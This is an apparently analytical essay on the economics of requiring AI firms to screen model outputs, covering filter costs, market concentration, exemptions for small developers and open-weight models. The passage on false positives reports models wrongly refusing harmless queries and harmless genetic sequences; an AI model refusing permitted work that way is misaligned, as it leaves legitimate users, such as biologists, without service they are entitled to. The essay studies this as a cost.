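The alternative is a guard model, a separate classifier that anyone can download. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes with three guard models for screening a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Two of the guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so each is more than twice the size of the chatbot it protects. Even with the smallest guard, which has 780 million parameters, the service ran at less than half its speed with a probe. A free classifier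 can therefore be expensive to run, especially for a firm that competes by offering a small, cheap model.

Large firms also have more reason to make screening efficient. Suppose the computation for one reply costs 0.3 cents. Cutting the screening overhead from 23.7 to 1 per cent saves $6.8 million a year on ten billion replies, but only $6,800 on ten million. The saving would pay for a team of engineers at the first firm and perhaps two weeks of one engineer's time at the second. So the running cost per request, which critics usually treat as the same for every firm, is likely to be lower for the largest developers too.

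### What a firm pays before the first request

AI labs publish their computing overhead but not what they spend on lawyers, data and testers. Hours and wages give a rough estimate of that spending. AEI quotes the hourly wages that California officials used to estimate the cost of a set of privacy rules: $100.61 for a lawyer, $91.14 for a software developer, $42.67 for a compliance officer and $25.91 for office staff.

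Two published figures help estimate the hours of work that screening requires. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation information for developers* reports that adding 69,000 curated examples to an early moderation model's training data raised its score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. Anthropic's testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat its new classifiers.

The table estimates the cost of two hypothetical screening duties. The narrow duty covers one kind of image, and the firm rents a classifier to meet it. The broad duty covers ten kinds of harm and requires constant monitoring. For this one, the firm builds its own classifier, using 69,000 examples for each harm, and does 1,700 hours of testing every quarter. A compliance officer takes a minute to check each example.

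| Fixed cost, first year | Narrow duty | | Broad duty | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and legal work | 300 hours | $30,000 | 2,000 hours | $201,000 |
| Labelled data | 10,000 images | $7,000 | 690,000 examples | $491,000 |
| Classifier | 240 hours to connect | $22,000 | 5,000 hours to build | $456,000 |
| Testing | 500 hours | $46,000 | 6,800 hours | $620,000 |
| Monitoring | None | – | One person on duty at all times | $227,000 |
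| Total | | $105,000 | | $1,995,000 |

The broad duty costs 19 times as much as the narrow one. Much of the cost also recurs every year, because the law, the model and the ways people misuse it keep changing.

These figures cover only wages, and a start-up without the right staff would pay contractors' rates. AEI found a market rate of $395 an hour for one kind of software engineer, more than four times the official figure. At that rate, the 740 hours of engineering under the narrow duty would cost $292,000 instead of $67,000. Published estimates for the EU's AI Act as a whole are higher still, but they cover far more than screening. Marino and Lane cite one of up to €400,000 for some types of system and another of up to 17 per cent of a system's total cost.

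A fixed cost of $2 million comes to 0.02 cents a reply for a firm that sells ten billion replies a year, and 20 cents for a firm that sells ten million. Whether 20 cents is a lot depends on the product. At Claude Sonnet 5's launch price on Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, a question and answer of about 375 words each cost 0.6 cents. A start-up selling answers at that price could not recover 20 cents. One selling edited pictures at 50 cents each would spend 40 per cent of its revenue on the broad duty, but only 2 per cent on the narrow one.

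### Renting a filter

In December 2024 AWS cut the price of its text filters by 80 per cent, to $0.15 per 1,000 units of text, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). A unit is up to 1,000 characters, so a 375-word answer takes about two units and costs $0.0003 to check. That is 5 per cent of the 0.6-cent price of the exchange, the same share that Amodei reports for Anthropic's own classifiers. For a model that costs a tenth as much to use, the share would be 50 per cent.

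At this price, ten million answers cost $3,000 a year to screen and ten billion cost $3 million. A firm that could build its own system for $2 million, and run it for almost nothing, would save money by building instead of renting only if it screened more than about 6.7 billion answers a year. European customers pay more, about €0.26 per 1,000 units in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, but screening ten million answers would still cost only about €5,200.

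Image filters are also cheap. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) gave a launch price of $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that rate, screening a picture that sells for 50 cents costs 0.3 per cent of its price. Microsoft also screens 5,000 images and 5,000 pieces of text a month for free.

OpenAI's moderation classifier is free, covers text and images, and can score a reply from an OpenAI model in the same request. The free tier allows 5,000 requests a day, according to OpenAI's *omni-moderation-latest* page, but a firm with ten million replies a year needs about 27,000 a day. The limits rise as a customer spends more on OpenAI's services, which is little help to a start-up that runs a competing model.

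Downloadable classifiers have no such limits, but their licences differ. Meta lets firms use the text version of Llama Guard 3 commercially for free, and requires a separate agreement only from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it was released. Meta's licence for the image version grants no rights to companies based in the European Union, where the ban on intimate images applies. Running a classifier can cost very little. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) put the cost of sorting 1,000 chatbot refusals at half a cent with a small classifier on a rented chip, against about $10 with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

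Small firms probably would buy screening from large ones, at least for common harms. But the sellers would have less power over them than one might expect from Salop and Scheffman's argument about raising rivals' costs. In 2023 Microsoft charged $0.75 per 1,000 pieces of text, the same as AWS did before it cut its price, and free classifiers now limit what either can charge. AWS also lets customers use its filters with models from OpenAI, Google and others, so a firm can buy screening from AWS without using it for models too.

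Rented filters miss some harmful content. AWS says its image filters block "up to 88%" of it, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025). At best, 12 of every 100 prohibited images would still get through, and a provider could hardly call that reliable prevention under the EU ban. The provider would need further safeguards, such as refusal training or limits on editing photographs of real people.

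The categories don't match the law either. OpenAI's classifier flags images meant to arouse, whereas the EU ban depends on whether a real person is identifiable and has consented. The classifier's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. OpenAI has a separate classifier for child abuse images, but only approved organisations may use it. A start-up can't lawfully collect such images to train its own classifier, so even a narrow screening duty can leave it dependent on a few suppliers.

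A supplier's updates also create work. OpenAI warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to recalibrate them when it updates the model. Burnat and Davidson argue that switching costs weaken the pressure customers can put on an AI vendor. Switching filters is easier than switching models, but a firm that switches still has to repeat its tests.

### Customers lost to false positives

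Anthropic's first classifiers made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of harmless queries. The new system refused 0.05 per cent in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On ten million queries, those rates would produce 38,000 and 5,000 wrongful refusals. If one wrongful refusal in a hundred costs the firm a customer worth $50 a year in profit, the new system would save a firm of this size $16,500 a year, and a firm with a thousand times the traffic $16.5 million.

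Handling appeals costs little. If 2 per cent of people who are wrongly refused complain, and an employee paid $25.91 an hour spends five minutes on each complaint, appeals cost about $22 per million queries at the lower error rate and $164 at the higher one. The lost customers cost more, at $250 and $1,900 respectively. Both are running costs, but only a large firm can justify spending heavily to reduce them.

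False positives would also affect some developers much more than others, which an average rate does not show. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Claude models respond to genetic sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused similar shares of the toxin sequences, 83 and 76 per cent, but Sonnet 5 refused 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones and Opus 4.8 only 6.6 per cent. The models themselves refused, rather than an output filter, but a filter that covers biology would have the same difficulty telling harmless sequences from toxins. Such errors would barely affect a general chatbot, because few of its users ask about genetic sequences. A start-up that sells only to biologists could lose a large part of its business.

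Specialists are often small firms, so this cost could fall mostly on them. They may also have an advantage, because a firm that knows its customers can tune a classifier to their work or verify who they are. Specialists could use that advantage if the law required a result and let firms choose how to achieve it, but not if it prescribed one standard filter.

### How many firms a market can hold

A standard model from economics gives a rough idea of how a fixed cost affects the number of competitors. Suppose n identical firms sell the same service and each chooses how much to supply. The price is

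p = a − bQ,

where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is the amount by which the price falls for each extra unit sold. Each firm pays c to serve one more unit and F to enter the market. A firm that supplies q units earns (p − c)q − F, and its profit is highest when

a − c − b(Q + q) = 0.

All the firms supply the same amount, so Q = nq, which gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)).

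The price then exceeds c by (a − c)/(n + 1), and each firm's profit is

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) − F.

Firms keep entering as long as they can make money. Entry stops when profit reaches zero, at

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF).

The number of firms therefore depends on the square root of the entry cost. The table shows how much the screening costs from the two invented duties would lower n + 1 in markets with different entry costs.

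| Entry cost without screening | Narrow duty adds $105,000 | Broad duty adds $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | −0.01% | −0.2% |
| $20 million | −0.3% | −5% |
| $1 million | −5% | −42% |

If n + 1 is 10.5 before the mandate, the market supports nine firms, and a tenth would lose money. Under the broad duty, it still supports nine where entry costs $500 million or $20 million, but only five where entry costs $1 million. With firms of equal size, the drop from nine to five raises the concentration index from 1,111 to 2,000 and widens the gap between the price and the cost of serving a customer by two thirds.

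A running cost raises c for every firm. If a is twice c, a filter that adds 1 per cent to c lowers n + 1 by 1 per cent, and one that adds 23.7 per cent, as Anthropic's first classifiers would have, lowers it by 23.7 per cent. In a market with a $20 million entry cost, those classifiers would have reduced the number of firms more than the whole fixed cost of a broad duty would. Computing overhead has fallen since then, which matters a great deal for competition.

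The inputs are illustrative, and the model omits much of what critics and defenders argue about. Its firms are identical, so it can't show which would leave, or how a large firm gains from lower running costs, better classifiers or a trusted name. It also omits differences in quality, the risk that a product fails, and the chance that screening attracts customers. Finally, it assumes the $2 million is unavoidable, although a firm that rents part of its screening would pay less.

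Having fewer firms is not always a loss, either. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that markets like this one tend to attract too many firms, because each newcomer spends F partly to take customers from the others. But their result concerns firms that all sell the same thing, and a start-up with a new idea adds more than another copy of an existing product.

### When the small firm is a customer of the large one

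Most AI start-ups buy a model from a larger developer, and several formal models of AI regulation cover that relationship. None uses data from real firms, but they help show which assumptions matter.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a deployer that builds its product on an established developer's model and later decides whether to switch to a newcomer's. An appendix adds a fixed cost F that is the same with either supplier. The deployer's profit is

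D(r − k − w)² / (4h) − F,

where r is revenue per unit of use, w the supplier's fee, k any other running cost, h the difficulty of adapting models in general, and D how easy this particular model is to adapt. When the deployer compares two suppliers, F appears on both sides and cancels out. A common fixed cost therefore does not alter the choice between them unless it is large enough to stop the deployer from operating at all.

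With r = 5, w = 2.25, h = 1 and D = 1, the deployer earns 1.89 before the fixed cost. A fixed cost of 0.2 only lowers its profit, while a fixed cost of 2 makes it shut down. If the running cost k rises from 0 to 0.25, profit before the fixed cost falls to 1.56 and the deployer also uses the model less.

This result counts against the claim that compliance costs alone drive customers to the largest developers. But it holds only if those costs are the same whichever model the customer picks, and Xu and colleagues note that costs specific to one supplier would have further effects. A deployer faces such a cost if a large developer's model comes with tested screening but the deployer has to arrange its own for a start-up's model.

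Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, explains why the large supplier might end up doing the screening. One developer sells an AI model to several competing firms, and all of them can pay for extra safety training. The developer's spending makes the model safer for every customer, so its return grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, the developer may spend so much that the customers spend nothing. Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum safety level never reduces investment in safety, but a strict requirement cuts profits and could make customers stop using the model or the developer leave the market. Tsoy considers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement.

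Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, are less optimistic about rules that apply only to the firms adapting a model. In their model, a weak rule of this kind can make the product less safe, because the developer knows its customers must reach the minimum anyway and cuts its own safety spending. This often leaves the developer better off at its customers' expense. Rules that cover both the developer and its customers can benefit everyone, because each side can count on the other's contribution. Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining.

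The disagreement matters for start-ups. California's companion-chatbot law, for example, places its duties on the chatbot's operator, which may be a small firm using someone else's model. If Laufer and colleagues are right, the model's developer may respond by screening less, and the operator would have to pay for more screening. The EU ban is less likely to have this problem because it can apply to both a general-purpose product and an app built on the same model.

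*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) identifies an advantage that small new firms have without regulation. A well-known company gives up some performance for safety because an unsafe model could damage its reputation. A new firm has less reputation to lose, so it can compete with much less data. A mandate that holds both to the same standard would remove part of that advantage, even if compliance were free. Defenders of mandates would call this fair, since the advantage comes from selling a less safe product.

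In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) find that policies which make downstream firms compete harder on quality raise the developer's profits and lower the downstream firms' profits. They don't model screening, but a rule that required published test results for filters might have the same effect, because each firm would have to buy better screening to keep up with its rivals.

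### Which firms would leave

**Deployers** would mostly survive either duty. Under a narrow duty, a firm that builds an image app can rent a filter and spend something like $100,000 on legal work, integration and testing. Under a broad one, it would probably rely on its model supplier for most of the screening, but it would still have to pay for monitoring and handling complaints. The smallest firms might drop features such as realistic pictures of people. The duties would have a larger effect on which developers deployers buy from. After the GDPR, websites that cut back on suppliers tended to keep the market leader, and deployers with a regulator to satisfy have a similar reason to choose a developer with a long test record.

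**Fine-tuners** are the most exposed. Their computing costs can be tiny. Xu and colleagues cite a project that fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters for about $3. Fine-tuners spend mainly on people and data. Qian and colleagues mention a legal assistant whose makers spent six months refining some 30,000 questions. A firm like this might enter the market for $1 million, the bottom row of the entry-cost table. A narrow duty would affect only fine-tuners that work with images, and would deter few of those. A broad duty could deter a large share, though many would stay in business by writing instructions for another company's model, as the Chinese rules encourage.

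Firms with many custom models also have to test the classifier with each one. At $46,000 a model, testing fifty image models under the narrow duty would cost $2.3 million, more than the entire broad duty costs a firm with one model. Automated compliance tools could remove most of that expense if regulators accept their results.

**Hosts** run the models themselves, so they can use probes and spread the cost of screening across all their customers. But a probe works only with the model it was trained on, so a host that offers 200 open-weight models would need 200 probes, or one guard model that costs more to run. Large cloud companies already sell filters and could include them in the price of hosting. Small hosts compete largely on price and have thin margins, so a 5 per cent rise in costs could decide whether they make a profit. A broad duty on hosts would probably push some small ones out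 of the market and send their customers to the large clouds, while a narrow duty would affect only those that host image models.

**Mid-sized developers**, which train their own models for tens of millions of dollars, could afford either duty. The broad duty would raise an entry cost of $20 million by up to a tenth, enough to lower n + 1 by about 5 per cent. Having poorer classifiers than the leaders would hurt these developers more than the expense, because their products would wrongly refuse more customers. That might slow their growth for years without forcing them to close.

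**Frontier developers** would spend little on screening compared with their training bills of $100 million or more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts only about five to eight companies with enough revenue to fall under the strictest part of the state's law on frontier models.

The market for language models sold to businesses is already concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of 2,770. But the leaders had changed places quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had 50 per cent of the market in 2023 and Anthropic had 12 per cent.

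Suppose twelve smaller developers divide the remaining 12 per cent equally. If a broad duty closes one of them and its customers move to the other developers in proportion to market share, the index rises by about 55 points. If it closes five, the index rises by about 295. Under the entry-cost model, a broad duty's effect among firms that train their own models would probably be closer to the first figure. A narrow duty would probably close none of them. Losses among fine-tuners and small hosts would be larger, but they would not appear in the index, which covers only the companies that make the models.

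## Whether exemptions for small developers work

An exemption would help fine-tuners and small hosts most, because they would lose most from a broad screening duty. But legislators wrote the best-known thresholds in AI law for the few firms that train the largest models, and the laws that contain those thresholds do not require output screening.

### The thresholds in late 2026

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
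|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53, frontier developers | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts about each new model; report serious incidents |
| California S.B. 53, large frontier developers | The same, with annual revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; summarise risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same two groups | Largely the same |
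| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, whatever the firm's size; the Commission can add others | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft |
| EU Digital Services Act, online platforms | All but firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million | Handle complaints, publish reports on moderation |
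| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Also assess and reduce risks; pay for independent audits |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law of the Californian kind.

Some of these laws can still lead to screening indirectly. S.B. 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises classifiers against biological weapons in that framework, it can't switch them off without changing the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. The code of practice for the EU's systemic-risk rules lists output filtering as one possible safeguard. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

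The broadest rules that require screening, or come close to it, are in the EU, China and the UK. They apply to firms of every size, so evidence on exemptions has to come mainly from other kinds of law.

### Whom each exemption helps

| Method | Small firms it protects | Small firms it fails to help | Risky firms it excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Start-ups with few sales | Hosts with high sales and thin margins | Laboratories living on investors' money |
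| User threshold | Specialists | Free services that suddenly become popular | Harmful sites with small audiences |
| Staff threshold | Small teams | Firms that employ many human reviewers | Tiny teams with millions of users |
| Compute threshold | Fine-tuners, hosts, deployers | Start-ups that train one large model | Developers that train efficiently |
| Lighter duties | Firms that can follow a short list | Firms that need a lawyer to learn which list applies | Those the omitted duties would have caught |
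| Later deadlines | Firms that need time to prepare | Firms still small when time runs out | Sites that close and reopen under new names |
| Free public tools | Firms with common problems | Firms in unusual fields or languages | None, because the duty remains |

Revenue is easy to check but a poor measure of what a developer can afford. California legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to S.B. 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Later amendments raised the threshold to $500 million.

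The first version of New York's RAISE Act instead counted a developer as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law uses California's revenue test and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The switch to revenue helps well-funded laboratories that have nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. A technology giant's subsidiary can't qualify as small in the same way, because California's test includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

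An exemption can also be too narrow to help many organisations. As enacted, the GDPR excused organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping records of their data processing, but only if the processing was occasional. Almost any firm with a payroll or a customer list processes personal data regularly, so few could use the exemption. EFF has a similar complaint about California's A.B. 412, whose exemption for non-commercial work covers academic and government institutions but not hobbyists or independent researchers.

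Lighter duties can work well if they are short and specific. Under S.B. 53, a frontier developer below $500 million in revenue has to publish its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Most developers already publish a document with this information when they release a model, and that document satisfies the requirement.

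Extra time to comply helps a firm less if it stays small. The three years that EU copyright law gives new platforms run out even if the platform still has few users. The Digital Services Act instead gives a firm 12 months after it stops being small, so the grace period starts when the firm needs it. Public tools can also help a firm while it is small, but they have to lower the cost of complying. S.B. 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would make training cheaper but do little to reduce a start-up's legal costs.

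### Staying below the line

Any threshold gives a firm just below it a reason to stay there. Suppose a duty costs $2 million a year and the firm keeps 20 per cent of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Crossing the threshold is then profitable only if it brings in more than $10 million in additional sales ($2 million divided by 0.2). A firm with sales of $500 million needs to grow by 2 per cent to cover the cost, while a firm with $10 million needs to double. A low threshold therefore discourages growth among the firms that might one day challenge the leaders. Setting it high nearly removes this effect but exempts many more firms.

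The best evidence that firms respond to size thresholds comes from French labour law. A French firm with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and to draw up a formal plan before larger layoffs. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

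In the model, the wider damage came from productive firms staying too small and from lost jobs. The estimated loss was 3.4 per cent of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained. By that measure the exemption protected small firms, partly because it gave productive ones a reason not to grow.

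Some of the clustering may reflect misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared tax returns with payroll records and concluded that some firms had under-reported their staff. Technology companies can similarly dispute how their users are counted. In February 2024 the messaging service Telegram reported 41 million monthly users in the EU, just under the 45 million that would have made it a very large platform, and the Financial Times later reported that EU officials were checking the number. The fashion retailer Zalando, with about 83 million monthly users, argued that only those who saw other sellers' products should count. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in September 2025.

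Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI thresholds. S.B. 53 has applied only since January 2026, and it covers too few large developers for a cluster to show up in statistics. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical prediction about a different threshold, the degree of openness at which a model qualifies for lighter rules. A developer that would prefer a closed release weighs the regulatory cost it would avoid by opening the model against the revenue it would lose. For some values of that cost and revenue, its best choice is to open the model exactly as far as the threshold.

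A developer near a compute threshold has an easier choice than a French manufacturer because it can avoid crossing the threshold without staying small. It can look for a more efficient training method, or let the finished model spend longer on each answer, which uses computing power that S.B. 53 doesn't count.

### Small firms with dangerous models

Size thresholds suit duties whose benefits grow with the number of customers, but they suit AI less well where a single user could do great harm. A ten-person firm could fine-tune a model on virology papers and sell it to a few hundred laboratories. If the model helped one customer make a pathogen, the harm could be great even though the firm's revenue was small. In S.B. 53, California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may require another law.

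Compute thresholds were meant to track danger more closely, because more training was thought to make a model more capable. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considerably weakened that case by reporting that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that S.B. 53 also counts.

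Most of those models are therefore not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks its strongest models may well exceed that threshold. But S.B. 53 requires reports and risk assessments only for frontier models, and encourages developers to report serious incidents involving other models. A competitor that matched the smaller Claude models without ever crossing the threshold would have no duties under the law, even with $10 billion in revenue.

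Public estimates show how little outsiders know about training compute. Brookings wrote that no existing model had reached 10²⁶ operations, while EconoTimes reported that David Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷. A threshold that only the developer can check relies on self-reporting, much like a French firm's count of its own staff.

A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time. Better hardware could bring more developers above it, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns, and better methods make the models below it more capable. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in just over two years. Lowering the threshold to cover that model would also cover more of the start-ups that Sacks wants to spare.

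California's procedure for updating its definitions is slow. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust who counted as a developer. Under the final law, a state agency recommends changes each year, which the legislature does not have to adopt. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The agency must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists which companies to cover among the main choices California still has to make.

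The EU handles the problem better, at least on paper. Its 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or reach. As a result, a small developer below the threshold can't be sure that it will stay exempt.

Measuring capability directly would remove the need for a proxy, but the available measures also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool with drawbacks as a legal or voluntary limit. It is measured before reinforcement learning, so a model could become much better at hacking without any change in its loss. Tests of specific dangerous abilities would detect that improvement,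 but a small firm would have to test its model to prove that it qualified for the exemption. The $10,000 automated test that O'Keefe and Frazier imagine would make this affordable if it were built.

California may be moving away from exemptions altogether. In November 2026, a group of state officials and outside experts recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are proposals, and the standards could still require little of most companies. But if they required the same tests of every company, they would bring back the fixed cost that the $500 million threshold removed.

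Whether small developers should be exempt from a screening requirement depends on how broad the requirement is. Exempting them from a narrow ban on intimate images would save each firm fairly little and would exempt many of the sites that do the damage. A broad requirement costs far more, so the case for exempting small firms is much stronger. Exempting most of them would be reasonable, as long as the few with dangerous models stayed covered.

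### Duties that arrive by contract

Even if a government exempts a small developer from screening outputs, the developer's business partners may require it anyway, as app stores already do. Google Play holds developers of every size responsible for stopping their AI apps from generating prohibited content, and requires a way for users to report offensive output inside the app. Apple requires apps with user-generated content to have a filter. The European Commission recently questioned both companies about nudification apps, which gives them a reason to enforce such rules more strictly.

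Insurers have begun to ask questions too. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A start-up whose insurer adopts them must go without that cover or buy it separately, probably after explaining its safeguards. Model suppliers also impose their own rules through their terms of use.

Business customers may matter most. Suppose a ten-person firm in Lyon fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer questions from a bank's customers. The model has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is

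6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

That is less than a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The firm then trains the model on another 50 million tokens, using 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of a model developer only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. The firm in Lyon has used about one hundred-thousandth of the amount that would trigger those duties. It still has some duties as the seller of an AI system, such as making sure customers know they are talking to a machine, but none of the laws on frontier models applies.

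A small developer's exemption doesn't cover a bank that buys its assistant. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps banks fully responsible for the technology services they buy and prescribes contract terms, however small the supplier. If the service supports an important function, the contract must let the bank inspect and audit the supplier. The Act doesn't mention output screening, but the bank asks for it because it will be responsible for what the assistant tells customers.

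In the table below, the contract is worth €400,000 a year and covers two million replies. A large competitor serves forty banks on the same terms and pays the same total as the small firm for testing, audit and insurance. The filter's price follows AWS's European rate, and the other figures are invented.

| Annual cost | Small firm, one bank | Large competitor, per bank |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating and managing the contract | €15,000 | €15,000 |
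| Rented filter | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Testing | €45,000 | €1,125 |
| Independent audit | €40,000 | €1,000 |
| Insurance | €20,000 | €500 |
| Total | €121,000 | €18,625 |
| Share of the contract | 30% | 5% |

When customers require screening in their contracts, a small firm exempt from the mandate pays much the same costs as if it were covered, and those costs favour its larger competitor in the same way. The firm can refuse such terms, as it could not refuse a mandate, and look for less demanding customers. But the customers that set these terms, such as banks, hospitals and public bodies, are often the ones a specialist most wants.

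Serving the second bank adds only €16,000 in costs if it accepts the first bank's tests and audit, but €101,000 if it insists on its own. A certificate that every bank recognised could therefore save this firm more than another exemption would. California's recently signed S.B. 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that could issue something similar. Customers would be free to ignore their findings, though, and a ten-person firm would still have to pay for the assessment.

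## What screening rules mean for developers who publish their weights

The firm in Lyon could start its business only because another developer had published the model it built on. That developer earns nothing from the bank and never sees the questions the bank's customers ask. Any classifier it supplies with the weights runs only if whoever downloads them chooses to run it.

A closed developer, one that keeps its weights and sells access, can meet a screening duty by adding a filter to its own servers, but a developer that publishes its weights doesn't have that option. A law therefore has to place the duty on someone else or require something other than screening from that developer.

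### Where a law could put the duty

| Who has the duty | What it demands | Who would struggle most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Filter training data, train in refusals, test before release | Universities, volunteers and small laboratories | Versions that others have modified |
| Host | Screen requests and outputs on its own machines | Small hosts with thin margins | Models that people run themselves |
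| Deployer | Screen what its app produces | Small firms building on published models | Private use without an app |
| Device maker | Build a check into the phone or computer | Volunteer-run operating systems | Devices whose owners control the software |

The best place to put a screening duty depends partly on the model's size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 44 top gaming graphics cards have. Hardly anyone can run that at home, so a duty on hosts would cover most private individuals' use of it. But many image generators fit on a single card, so a duty on hosts would miss much of their use.

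It is harder to say who is responsible for a model once others have modified it. The Atlantic Council asks how an American ban on Chinese models would apply to one that a US start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Lawmakers drafting a screening law would have to settle similar questions for every model that several parties develop, modify or host.

### Cleaning the data before training

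The original developer can at least control what its model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how much that helps. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents about dangerous biology, using a list of suspicious terms and, in one version, a classifier that checked the documents the list flagged.

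The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge related to biological weapons, and performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tasks. The effect also resisted tampering, which matters most for published weights. It withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if a user or search tool supplied it.

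Anthropic reported a smaller effect in August 2025. Its filter cut a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about weapons by about a third, without noticeably harming the model's other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. That share would be higher for a smaller model, because the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. If filtering took 1 per cent for their model, it would take 10 per cent for a model a tenth as large trained on the same text, and 0.01 per cent for one a hundred times as large. Small developers could avoid this extra computation by using a public dataset that someone else had filtered.

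For image models, the loss of quality from filtering can be a bigger problem than the extra computation. In November 2022 the British company Stability AI released version 2.0 of its image model Stable Diffusion, trained on data filtered to remove adult images. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained about the results. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter. Anyone who disliked both could keep using version 1.5. A developer that publishes its weights therefore competes with its own older models, which the law can't make safer.

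### A check on the device

China's national standard for generative AI requires screening on the user's own device when a service's model runs there. Under Section 6.7, in CSET's translation, the user must activate the service through an official channel. The device must then check what the model generates, using keyword lists or similar technology, and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. The provider must send new keywords and security settings whenever the device goes online, fix security flaws, and repeatedly remind users who are missing major updates.

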